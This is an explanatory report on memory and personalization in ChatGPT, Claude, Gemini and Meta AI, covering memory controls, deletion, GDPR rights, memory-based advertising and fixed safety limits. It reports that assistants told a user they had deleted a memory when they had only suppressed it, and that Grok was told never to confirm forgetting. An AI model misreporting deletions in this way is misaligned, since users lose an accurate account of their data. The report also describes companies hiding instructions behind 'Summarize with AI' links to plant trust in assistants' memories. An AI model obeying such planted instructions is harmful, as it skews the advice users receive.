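Users can influence what an assistant records about them by how they phrase a request. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite revealing messages, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. Over 94% of the rewritten requests no longer linked the user to the sensitive information. But rewriting also removes details that could improve the assistant's answer.

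### What outsiders can add

Companies have also tried to add entries to the memories that assistants keep about users. An assistant that processes a link or a document can mistake an instruction inside it for the user's. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding such instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. People who clicked a button expected a summary, but the link also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

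Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such instructions from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies were real businesses in fields including health and finance, and one sold security software. Microsoft counted attempts, and says that success varied between assistants and over time and that several reported attacks no longer worked. Still, a memory planted by a single click could affect advice for months.

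Microsoft advises users to delete any memories they don't remember creating. By that rule, the people in Dash and colleagues' study would have had to delete nearly every memory saved about them. Showing where each memory came from would help more, but the agents that Mao and colleagues tested often saved claims without their sources.

### Reading and correcting it

The table compares the main controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as of late 2026. They vary by plan and country.

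| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | A summary that may omit details | A list of all saved topics | A summary sorted into categories |
| Correct | Edit the summary or type a correction | Edit a topic or tell Claude in a chat | Edit the summary or type a request |
| Switch off | Turn memory off, with the option to delete what the summary shows | Pause memory, or reset it and delete everything | Turn memory off; past chats remain until the user deletes them |
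| Keep one chat out of memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat, or memory off for that chat | Temporary chat |

Gemini's summary is the newest of these features. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the summary also shows a history of changes. Google officially offers it only to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge could open it with a free account elsewhere. Before this, users could ask Gemini what it remembered, but *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes the answers as inconsistent and often incomplete.

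Claude gives users more control over what it remembers about sensitive topics. Anthropic says that if a user allows Claude to save this information, a notice appears each time it does, and withdrawing permission deletes what it has already saved. Claude never saves some information, such as immigration status or criminal history, even if the user asks.

Private chat options differ in what they protect. A temporary chat in ChatGPT never adds to memory, but it can use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before starting. In Gemini, a user can turn off personalization for one chat, but Google warns that Gemini may still use that chat to personalize others. Using a temporary chat in Gemini prevents this. When Google introduced temporary chats, it said it would keep them for up to 72 hours and not train on them, according to PhoneArena's *Gemini update adds private Temporary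 Chats and smarter personalization*.

Claude's incognito chats don't appear in the user's history or add to memory, but on a work account, the organization can obtain them through a data export. If an employee used an incognito chat on a work account to ask about her medication, her employer could still find out.

### Deleting a chat or a memory

If Ines has let Claude remember sensitive topics and deletes the chat in which she mentioned her epilepsy, Claude keeps any memory it made from that chat until she deletes the memory too. Under the earlier system, Anthropic updated Claude's summary within 24 hours of a deletion to remove the deleted conversation. The switch to separate topics made individual memories easier to edit, but deleting a chat now removes less of what Claude remembers from it.

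Deleting only the memory may not be enough either, because the assistant can find the same fact elsewhere. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, and to remove the information from files and connected apps. Under Google's instructions for connected apps, which predate the new summary, the user similarly has to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app. For Ines, that could mean disconnecting all of Gmail to hide one email about a hospital appointment. She could delete the email instead, but Google says this may take days to affect Gemini.

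A deleted fact may also remain in other memories the assistant derived from it. If the assistant separately noted that Ines avoids driving, deleting the word "epilepsy" would not remove that note.

Some deletions have also appeared not to work. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, tested several assistants in July 2025. Bogen writes in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that some memories disappeared on request, but in other cases the assistant suggested it had removed a memory and then, when pressed, said it was only suppressing it.

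This is weak evidence about how often deletion fails. Bogen doesn't give the number of tests, and a reader who tried to reproduce the result with ChatGPT could not. Assistants also describe their own storage unreliably, and the assistant might have found the fact in an old chat. A company could settle the question by letting auditors inspect what it still stores. Bogen notes that xAI instead instructed its assistant Grok, through the system prompt, never to confirm to users that it had forgotten something.

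Ellis tried a similar test on Gemini in November 2026. After she told it to remove the fact that she had two cats, it could no longer give the number, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats. If the deleted fact were about an illness, a trace like that could reveal almost as much as the original note.

OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. It may also train models on chats and remembered information unless the user has opted out, and deleting a memory doesn't undo training that has already happened.

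### Legal rights over inferred traits

The GDPR gives people in Europe the right to see their personal data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. These rights can cover an assistant's guesses as well as facts the user supplied. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* that an examiner's comments on a candidate's accountancy exam answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a note that a user "fears failure" is that user's personal data even if the assistant inferred it and got it wrong.

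The right to see data therefore covers more than a settings page shows. A user can ask for inferences that a company left out of its summary, although the company may withhold some material to protect trade secrets or other people's rights. Some inferences also get the stricter protection for special categories of data. The same court held in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. For example, a calendar entry that shows someone is getting counseling could qualify even if it never mentions health.

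The right of correction is harder to apply to a guess. Ines can easily show that an assistant has recorded the wrong city for her, but she may have no way to disprove a note that she is insecure. In *Nowak*, the court suggested that an examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they failed to record what the examiner thought. An assistant's note could pass that test and still describe the person badly. Ines could ask the company to add her objection to the record, but having the note erased would usually suit her better.

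A user has a strong claim to erasure if the company relied on her consent to process her data and she withdraws it, or if the company no longer needs the data. The right has exceptions, including for data that a company needs for legal claims.

The rights to see, correct and delete a record are less useful if nobody can read it, as with the learned numbers that represent each user in P-RLHF. For now this mostly affects research systems, since commercial assistants mainly store text.

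Courts can also order a company to keep what users have deleted. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including those users had deleted. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September. The digital rights group EFF objected that people ask ChatGPT medical and financial questions and deserve the right to delete their data. It said losing that right could discourage them from using chatbots in beneficial ways.

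A conversation can be preserved without staying in the assistant's memory. Ines's deleted chat could stop influencing the assistant's answers to her but remain in an archive for lawyers. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to avoid awkward emails, but it is much worse for someone who deleted a chat because it could be used against them.

### When the summary shows less than the model uses

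A readable summary gives users some control, but they can't correct what it leaves out. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". A list of sources may appear below a personalized answer, but it may not show everything that shaped the answer. Gemini has had a label for answers that use saved information, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label sometimes appears by mistake.

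Companies have a reason to make these summaries tactful. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's Bing, on an early plan to let users see and edit their profiles. People were so offended by descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies" that the team hid the profiles. As a result, users could not dispute the guesses they would most have wanted to correct.

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option raises a similar problem. It makes the assistant refer to a detail less often but doesn't delete the source. This might be enough to keep Ines's epilepsy out of an email. But if the detail still affected the answers she received, she would find that harder to notice because the assistant would mention it less.

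Claude's full list of topics is better in this respect, though Claude's chat search can find details that aren't on the list. Even a complete list shows only what the assistant has stored, not how it uses that information. Ines could read that she has epilepsy, confirm it, and never learn that the assistant has been omitting jobs that involve travel from its career advice.

To find that out, she would have to compare answers with and without the memory. Gemini's "Try without personalization" button regenerates a personalized answer without using information about the user. In ChatGPT she could repeat the question in an unpersonalized temporary chat, and in Claude she could start a chat with memory off. One comparison proves little, but if jobs that involve travel kept appearing only without memory, she would have good reason to edit the note or tell the assistant that she can travel.

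## Engagement, lock-in and advertising built on personal memory

The notes that Ines edits are also worth money to the company that keeps them. Memory might bring people back more often or make switching to a competitor inconvenient, and it can help a company sell ads. Companies therefore have a reason to remember more about people than they need to give good answers. The evidence that they use personal information for advertising is solid, but there is much less evidence that they use memory to keep users.

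### Whether memory keeps people coming back

The argument about engagement assumes, first, that a company earns more when people use its assistant more. This is true of ChatGPT's free plan, because OpenAI places ads below answers, and more answers mean more room for ads. It is less clearly true of subscribers, who pay the same fee however many messages they send, while each message adds to the company's costs, although a subscriber who never opens the app will probably cancel.

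The argument also assumes that memory brings people back. Companies advertise it that way. CJR quotes OpenAI's line, "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes." In the four-week British trial, memory did not make a chatbot more engaging, but the participants had agreed to talk to it every weekday, so the trial couldn't show whether memory would have brought them back on their own.

Finally, the company has to put bringing people back ahead of serving them. The evidence for this is mostly about flattery. People were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot, which the researchers called a "perverse incentive" for developers. A company that judged its memory features only by return visits could keep the flattering ones without intending to.

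OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This promise is narrow, since a company could keep it and still optimize for how many days a month people come back.

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that people also return to an assistant because its memory is useful. Patients return to a doctor who knows their history, and few people consider this manipulation. Return visits therefore can't show whether a memory feature is good or bad for users.

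A trial that randomly switched memory on or off could separate the two explanations if it also measured what people get done. Suppose someone needs eight messages to plan a week's meals without memory and three with it. If they then come back more often, it is probably because the assistant saves them time, and an ad-funded company even has less room for ads in each planning session. It would be more worrying if the plan still took eight messages and people stayed longer because the assistant kept asking about their sister's wedding. Researchers could also ask people a month later whether the time was well spent and whether they still enjoy the conversations they return to. Companies could settle much of this themselves by publishing the measures they use to decide whether to keep a memory feature.

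### The cost of leaving

A switching cost is the time, money or inconvenience of moving from one product to another, apart from the new product's price. If $V$ is what an assistant is worth to a user after paying for it, and $c$ is the switching cost, moving makes sense only if

$$V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}} > c$$

Suppose two assistants are equally good, but you would put a value of $40 on the time and poor answers involved in teaching the new one about yourself. Your current provider could then charge you up to $40 more in total, or make the service worse by the same amount, before you would gain by leaving. A tool that transferred three-quarters of what the old assistant had learned about you would cut this margin to $10.

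A user can easily retype some of what they lose, such as a diet or a job title. It is harder to replace years of searchable conversations, links to email and calendars, and tastes that the assistant inferred but the user never stated. The numbers a system learns for each user would be the hardest to move. In P-RLHF, for example, a user's ten weights apply to components that exist only in that system, so another company's model could not use them.

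However, switching assistants is hard partly because the memory is useful. People can also use two assistants at once at little or no cost, and companies compete for new users with free plans and tools for importing their memories from another assistant. This competition helps people who are choosing an assistant more than it helps someone with three years of history whose provider raises its price or adds more ads.

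### Moving a memory to another assistant

Google launched a tool in March 2026 for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes how it works. The user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it has stored. The user then pastes the summary into Gemini and clicks "Add memory". Anthropic has a similar tool for Claude.

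The old company doesn't have to build anything for this to work, but its assistant has to answer the prompt fully. A company that wanted to keep its users could instruct the assistant to give a short answer or none. Companies have a clear interest in making memories easy to import and much less interest in making them easy to export.

A summary can carry a person's job, family, projects and stated preferences, but not the conversations behind them, so the new assistant can't check when the user said something or whether it was a joke. Gaertner similarly argues that such a log records what a system inferred people meant more than what they said. If ChatGPT had wrongly concluded that someone was a Nirvana fan, Gemini would receive the mistake in text the user had pasted, so it would look like something the user had confirmed. A careful user can read the summary and correct it before importing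 it.

The right to data portability in the EU's GDPR lets people get the data they provided to a company in a machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, have it sent directly to another company. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically, based on consent or a contract. European regulators interpret "provided" to include data that a company observes as someone uses a service, but not what it infers from that data.

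A user could therefore demand their chats in a reusable form, but probably not the assistant's conclusions about the user. The separate right to see personal data covers those conclusions, but it does not require the company to supply them in a form another assistant can use. The user may not lose much, because a new assistant could draw its own conclusions from the original chats and might avoid some of the old one's mistakes. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further and requires continuous, real-time portability, but only for services the European Commission has designated.

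### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. Its user Q&A page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says they can appear on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Ads don't appear on more expensive plans, in temporary chats, or in accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18. OpenAI estimates age partly from how and when someone uses ChatGPT and what they discuss.

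To pick an ad, OpenAI's system compares the subject and apparent purpose of the conversation with each ad's text and landing page, and with the advertiser's hints and targeting choices. If several ads qualify, relevance and the advertisers' bids help determine which comes first. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages. The chosen ad appears below the answer with a label.

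If the user has ad personalization on, the system can also draw on past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads. It can use personalized answers too, so a remembered detail that appears in an answer may then influence an ad. Users can exclude past chats and memory with a separate setting. Those who turn off ad personalization still get ads, based on the current chat and basic context such as their general location and language.

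Memory can raise advertising revenue by helping to match ads to users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns now use bids per click or bids optimized for outcomes. Suppose an advertiser pays $2 per click, and 1% of people click on an ad chosen from the current chat alone. The platform then earns an average of 2 cents each time it shows the ad. If memory improved the match enough to raise the share who click to 1.5%, the platform would earn 3 cents, or 50% more from the same conversation.

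Advertisers don't receive anyone's chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks. This prevents the most obvious breach of privacy, but a click can still reveal something about the user if the advertiser knows that only a narrow group could have seen the ad. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (February 2026), OpenAI promised safeguards against narrow targeting, but by August it was promoting "custom audiences", which on other platforms usually let a business target people on its own customer lists.

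The rules are stricter in Europe. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires consent for personalized ads, which can use earlier chats, but not for generic ads, which rely on the current chat, location, time of day and device type. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of someone who asks for help choosing a mattress and gets an ad based on that question, without any use of memory. OpenAI tells users that personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

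People on the free plan can also refuse ads entirely, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

### A fast-growing business

CJR reported that annualized revenue from the ads passed $100 million within six weeks. At the end of August, OpenAI announced that the rate had reached $1 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that by October the company had more than 100,000 advertisers and sold ads in 83 countries. In early December its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

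An annual rate scales revenue from a short period up to a full year, so one based on the year's busiest shopping days probably overstates what OpenAI will earn. In April, the company expected $2.5 billion in ad revenue for all of 2026, according to The Daily Upside.

OpenAI's ad revenue has plenty of room to grow. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, so even the $3 billion rate comes to only $2.50 per person a year. Going by eMarketer figures, Meta earns roughly $50 a year for each person its ads reach. The two audiences aren't measured the same way, but the gap gives OpenAI a strong reason to show more ads or to match them better to users, and memory helps with matching.

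The best argument for advertising in assistants is that it pays for free access. Most people who use an assistant don't subscribe, and without ads they might get a weaker model or fewer messages. A relevant ad can also be useful to someone who is already shopping. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. But it gave no figures, and people who don't dismiss an ad may simply be ignoring it.

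### Conversations without ads

The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* bars ads in conversations involving political persuasion, sensitive health conditions, serious mental distress, and personal difficulties such as grief, loneliness, unstable housing and serious financial hardship. It also bars ads in conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, which weakens one reason to encourage that dependence. However, a lonely user who talks to ChatGPT every evening may also come back to it for recipes and shopping, where ads are allowed.

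A conversation that mentions a sensitive subject in passing may still show ads. In April, OpenAI also stopped blocking ads from all medical, legal and financial advice by default. Search Engine Journal points out that the new policy no longer matches the launch announcement, which ruled out ads near health topics. In the United States, approved companies can now advertise products such as dietary supplements, health insurance and personal loans. OpenAI still bans ads for debt settlement, gambling, dating and political causes.

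These exclusions determine where an ad can appear, but they don't specify whether a memory from an excluded conversation can help select an ad in a later one. If Ines discusses her epilepsy, she should see no ads in that chat, but the saved note about it might still affect which travel insurance ads she sees a month later. The rules would be clearer if they applied the restriction to the memory as well as the conversation.

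### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. In its announcement, Meta gives the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots.

Meta promises not to use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads, but it doesn't extend that promise to recommended posts. Conversations on WhatsApp don't affect a person's other Meta accounts unless the person has linked the accounts in Meta's Accounts Center.

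Users can adjust their ad preferences, but MacRumors (2025) reported that they could opt out only by avoiding Meta AI. Meta excluded conversations from before the start date and did not initially introduce the change in the EU or the UK. In November 2026, a Japanese government working group that examined four large platforms reported that Meta uses adults' exchanges with Meta AI for advertising, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026).

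People who never talk to Meta AI may be affected too. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) found that Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user. If a friend asks Meta AI for help planning your birthday, Meta can collect what the friend writes about you.

Data collected for advertising is now also used to personalize assistants' answers. Meta has long used people's activity on other companies' websites and apps to target ads. In June 2026 it announced that it would also use this data to personalize Meta AI's answers, starting in July in the United States and several other countries (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). Users can turn off this personalization, but Meta still collects the data. A person's shopping history can therefore influence what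 the assistant tells them, although no advertiser pays for a particular answer under this arrangement.

Google had not used Gemini conversations to target ads when eMarketer compared it with Meta after Meta's announcement. That comparison is now about a year old, and Google has the same commercial reasons as Meta to start doing so. Anthropic announced in early 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. The company depends on subscriptions and business customers, but it still benefits if people find it hard to leave.

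### When an answer itself serves an advertiser

These practices are easy to confuse with paid influence on answers. Suppose Marta, who still hopes to open her café, asks ChatGPT for a lemon tart recipe.

| Kind of influence | What Marta might see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An ad beside the answer | An ordinary recipe, with an ad for baking tins below it | OpenAI sells these ads |
| An ad chosen using memory | The same recipe, with an ad for commercial ovens | OpenAI confirms that it can use memory this way |
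| An answer altered for an advertiser | A recipe that recommends a sponsor's flour | OpenAI denies doing this, and there is no public evidence that it does |

Marta can see that the second ad is an ad, even if it feels intrusive. If a sponsor had influenced the recipe, she couldn't tell why it mentioned that brand. Memory would make this worse, because the assistant could use facts about her business to justify recommending the flour.

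OpenAI says that ads run on systems separate from the model that writes answers. Critics reply that users have to take this on trust. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't check for subtle changes without access to the training data, and doubts that advertisers will settle for a labeled box for long. The second concern has some basis. Growl, a marketing company, relays a December 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI had considered both sponsored content inside answers and ads generated from a user's memory. OpenAI had released neither at the time.

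In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These let a user who clicks on an ad chat with an assistant sponsored by the business. They don't alter ChatGPT's own answers, but someone used to getting advice from ChatGPT may be less guarded with a sponsored assistant that talks in much the same way.

An assistant's answer can also favor a company that has paid someone other than the assistant's maker. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the advertising agencies' trade body IPA, describes articles that TIME writes for AI systems to read, including information that brands pay to make available. An assistant that draws on such an article may omit the "sponsored" label from its answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly blocked this content. The companies that planted instructions in assistants' memories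 were likewise trying to influence answers without paying the assistant's maker.

Users might well miss this kind of influence. In the experiments on political topics, people overlooked bias in favor of their own views and were only slightly more suspicious of an assistant that covertly argued against them. A paid recommendation for flour would be even harder to notice, because most people have no firm opinion about flour. However, none of these experiments involved advertising, and people may be more suspicious of brand names than of political arguments.

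Outsiders could test for sponsored answers without seeing the training data. They could ask the assistant thousands of shopping questions before and after a company starts to advertise, and check whether its recommendation rate changed more than the rates for similar companies that don't advertise. If the assistant normally names a brand in 20% of answers, about 290 answers before and 290 after would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Detecting a rise to 22% would take about 6,500 before and 6,500 after. If the assistant favored sponsors only with certain users, testers would also need accounts with different memories, and enough questions for each.

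## Limits that personalization may not change

Users should have a lot of influence on an assistant's answers, unlike advertisers, who should have none. But users' influence needs limits, because some people would reward an answer that harms them or somebody else. A fixed limit is a rule on the assistant's behavior that no user's preferences, memory or feedback can loosen. One example is Gârbacea's proposal to keep safety-critical information the same for everyone.

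### Three tiers of rules

Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of rules in 2023. The first tier is the law of a country or of a body such as the European Union, which neither companies nor users can set aside. In the second, the company that provides the assistant may add restrictions or requirements of its own. Users make their choices in the third tier, among the options that the first two leave open. In symbols, the answers available to user $u$ are

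$$S_u = L \cap C \cap P_u$$

where $L$ contains the answers the law permits, $C$ those the company permits and $P_u$ those that fit the user's choices. Suppose the law forbids instructions for making a bomb, and a company that runs a homework app also rules out betting tips. A student can still ask for short answers in Spanish. But an answer has to be in all three sets, so nothing in the student's record can bring back the betting tips.

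Users cannot change these limits, but legislators can amend those set by law, and a company can weaken its own rules at any time.

### What users of ChatGPT and Claude can change

OpenAI sets out its second-tier rules in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Every rule or instruction has one of five levels of authority, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list in descending order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. (Developers here are businesses that build on OpenAI's models.) If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which rules a user can change:

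| Kind of rule | Example | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | Users and developers can't change it |
| User-level default | Truthfulness, objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Tone, style | An instruction or a hint from the context |

OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 but kept this hierarchy, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). However, it moved one principle, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, from root level down to user level.

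The revision of OpenAI's Model Spec added a section on context, including memories. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference the model has inferred can never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher authority. The model also shouldn't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference, or claim to have deleted a memory unless it knows it has. In one example, a user who once mentioned her pregnancy asks the model to write a message to her colleagues, and the model has to leave the pregnancy out.

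Under these rules, the model may relax honesty only when a user or developer explicitly instructs it to. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users may ask for a particular perspective. The model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Lena could therefore ask for the best case for bus lanes and get it, but ChatGPT shouldn't give her the same one-sided answer just because it infers from its saved memories of her that she would enjoy it. This distinction is sensible but relies on accurate memories. Mao and colleagues found that agents sometimes overstate a user's claims in their notes. A stray remark could therefore come to look like a standing instruction.

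The rules for people in distress are stricter. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its self-harm guidance to cover delusions and mania, saying the model should acknowledge what the person feels without reinforcing false beliefs. OpenAI also added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they regard it as a companion.

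Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but it also contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is not supposed to weigh these constraints against anything else. Users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback, and they can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal problems, but only if there is no sign of danger. A remembered request to stop suggesting help would therefore no longer apply in a crisis, when following it could do the most harm.

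Claude's constitution treats honesty almost as strictly as its hard constraints and rules out even white lies. A persuasive essay that a user requests doesn't count as a lie, because both Claude and the user know it is meant to persuade. So Claude could write Lena's case for bus lanes too.

Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec and found compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover everything from tone to safety, so the totals don't measure how often a model broke a hard rule. The tests also predate the October revision. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the new version.

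### Penalties and constraints

A developer can discourage harmful answers by subtracting points for them, or rule them out altogether. The two methods give the same result for most users but not for those with unusual preferences. Suppose the assistant picks the answer with the most points, a safe answer earns 0.5 points from everyone, and a harmful one carries a penalty of 2. A user whose preferences give the harmful answer more than 2.5 points before the penalty will still receive it, unless the developer has ruled it out.

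| | Reward for the harmful answer | After the penalty | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 1 | −1 | The safe answer |
| One user | 3 | 1 | The harmful answer |

The model in this table maximizes the user's reward $r_u$ minus a penalty for the expected harm $h$:

$$\max_y \; r_u(y) - \lambda h(y)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Doubling it would protect the user in the second row, whose reward is 3, but not someone whose reward is 5. A constraint limits the harm directly:

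$$\max_y \; r_u(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(y) \le \tau$$

The model can choose only among answers whose expected harm is at most $\tau$, so the user's reward for an answer above that limit makes no difference.

Personalized training makes penalties for harmful answers less reliable. A pooled reward model averages one person's enthusiasm for such answers with everyone else's dislike of them, while a personal reward model preserves that enthusiasm. Reward scales can also differ between users, a problem Poddar and colleagues had to correct, so the same penalty might be decisive for one person and trivial for another.

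A constraint requires someone to estimate the harm and choose a threshold, and it forbids an answer just over that threshold, however useful the answer would be. Penalties are better for small, common faults such as mild flattery, where a bit more or less hardly matters. Constraints make more sense for severe harm that a user's approval can't make up for.

Training a model to obey a constraint without exception is also difficult. The separate safety reward that Han and colleagues used for Meta AI works like a penalty, so a large enough reward for approval can outweigh it. A developer can instead have a second system check each finished answer without seeing the user's preferences. The user's enthusiasm then doesn't affect the decision, though the check will sometimes be wrong.

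### When the safe answer depends on the user

Applying the same limits to everyone is not always enough. A recipe with peanuts is harmless to most people but could kill someone with an allergy, so the assistant needs to know about the allergy and act on it.

*CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ten models would take account of a risk specific to the user. At the start of each conversation, the user mentions a severe allergy, a phobia, a physical limitation or a trauma, followed by three unimportant facts. After three trivia questions, the user asks excitedly about an activity that would put them at risk. Each of the 337 cases has five versions. In three of these, one to three other people badly want to do the activity, and in another, three people have preferences unrelated to it. To pass, a model had to acknowledge the risk and give suitable advice, but it didn't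 have to advise against the activity.

All the models did worse when even one other person wanted to do the dangerous activity, and scores generally fell further with each additional person. Adding three people with unrelated preferences lowered scores much less, so most of the decline came from the conflict rather than the longer text. Asking the models to consider the user's personal risks helped a lot, while telling them to "be helpful and harmless" did not.

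These models date from 2024, and one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, also graded the answers. Current models may well do better. But the test was easy in one respect, because the user had stated the danger a few messages earlier. If the user had mentioned it months earlier, a memory system would also have had to save that information and retrieve it at the right time.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the value of such background in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*. They wrote 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas, such as health and relationships, with and without details about the user. The details raised the safety scores of six models by an average of 43.2%, partly because the test gave higher scores to answers that fitted the user's circumstances. The researchers also built an agent that first asks the user for the most relevant details. It improved scores by up to 31.6% and asked only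 2.7 questions on average, which suggests that an assistant can often learn the relevant details without storing a large profile.

*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to respect such sensitivities when recommending films and games. For example, a parent might want a film about a woman fighting monsters for an eight-year-old who is afraid of guns. *Resident Evil* matches the plot but contains guns, so the paper's preferred recommendation is *Coraline*.

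For films, each of 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore, has weights $w_i$ for five kinds of content, including violence and frightening scenes. A parents' guide rates each kind from 0 to 3, which gives the severity $s_i$. The risk for this user is

$$\text{risk} = \max\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{3\sum_i w_i},\; v\right)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the film contains something the user specifically needs to avoid and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone can't bear to see animals die, and the weights are split equally between violence and frightening scenes. A film with a rating of 1 for both has a risk of only 0.33. If a dog dies in it, $v$ is 1 and the risk rises to 1, however mild the rest of the film. The specific trigger therefore acts as a veto.

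The models first learned from lists with the unsafe titles removed, then received rewards for relevant recommendations and penalties for unsafe ones. They committed up to 96.5% fewer violations than the best system trained only for good recommendations, and their film recommendations were at least as good as GPT-4's. However, the training labels and the test came from the same databases, so the result is little evidence of how the models handle dangers that nobody has tagged. A language model also inferred each user's sensitivities from Reddit posts, and some of its guesses may be wrong.

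### Tightening a limit without loosening it

These studies give good reason to let personal information make an assistant more careful. They don't show that it should ever make one less careful. This suggests a one-way rule, under which personal information may tighten a limit but not loosen it. If $S_0$ contains the answers an assistant may give an adult it knows nothing about, then for every user

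$$S_u \subseteq S_0$$

The rule exists mainly because people have more reason to lie about some things than others. Hardly anyone gains from inventing an allergy, but someone who wants dangerous information might gain from inventing a profession. Recording an allergy by mistake also does less harm, since the user only misses some food they would have enjoyed, while recording a qualification by mistake could get somebody killed. If a model has learned from feedback which users reward harmful answers, the rule also stops it from treating their approval as permission. Anthropic's constitution has a weaker version, in which Claude should examine a request to unlock a behavior more closely than a request to be careful.

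Paul, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months, asks for cocktail recipes for his sister's party. The assistant would give a stranger the recipes. The one-way rule allows it to withhold them from Paul, but that isn't necessarily a good idea. He may be the host and not plan to drink, and a refusal would punish him for mentioning his recovery. Giving him only alcohol-free recipes without telling him why would be worse, because he couldn't object.

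The assistant could include some good alcohol-free drinks or ask once whether he wants them. This fits the revised Model Spec. Under the passages Mowshowitz quotes from it, the model may point out what a user could later regret, such as sending an angry email, but must not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts he will eventually make. It would be different if Paul had told the assistant in January never to help him with alcohol, whatever he said later. He would then have set the limit himself, and a day's delay before he could lift it might be reasonable.

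Paul must also be able to return to the ordinary limit. If tightening were permanent, a ten-year-old note about drinking would restrict him forever, much as outdated preferences tie other users to their past. The rule should only stop him from going beyond $S_0$.

Suppose a user says she is a nurse and asks for the maximum dose of a sedative. Much of what a nurse needs is in public reference works, so an assistant can give it to any adult with the usual warnings. It can also adjust its vocabulary and level of detail to suit her job. But her claim is weak grounds for sharing information that the assistant withholds from strangers, because anyone can type it, and people with bad intentions would do so more often once they learned that it worked.

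The rule is too strict if someone reliable has checked the user's qualifications. A hospital that gives an assistant to its nurses knows who they are, so it can set a different limit for all of them as a second-tier rule. Anthropic's constitution goes further and lets Claude give more latitude on maximum doses when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people sometimes pretend to be doctors. This is more useful to doctors, but it leaves the model to decide what counts as good evidence.

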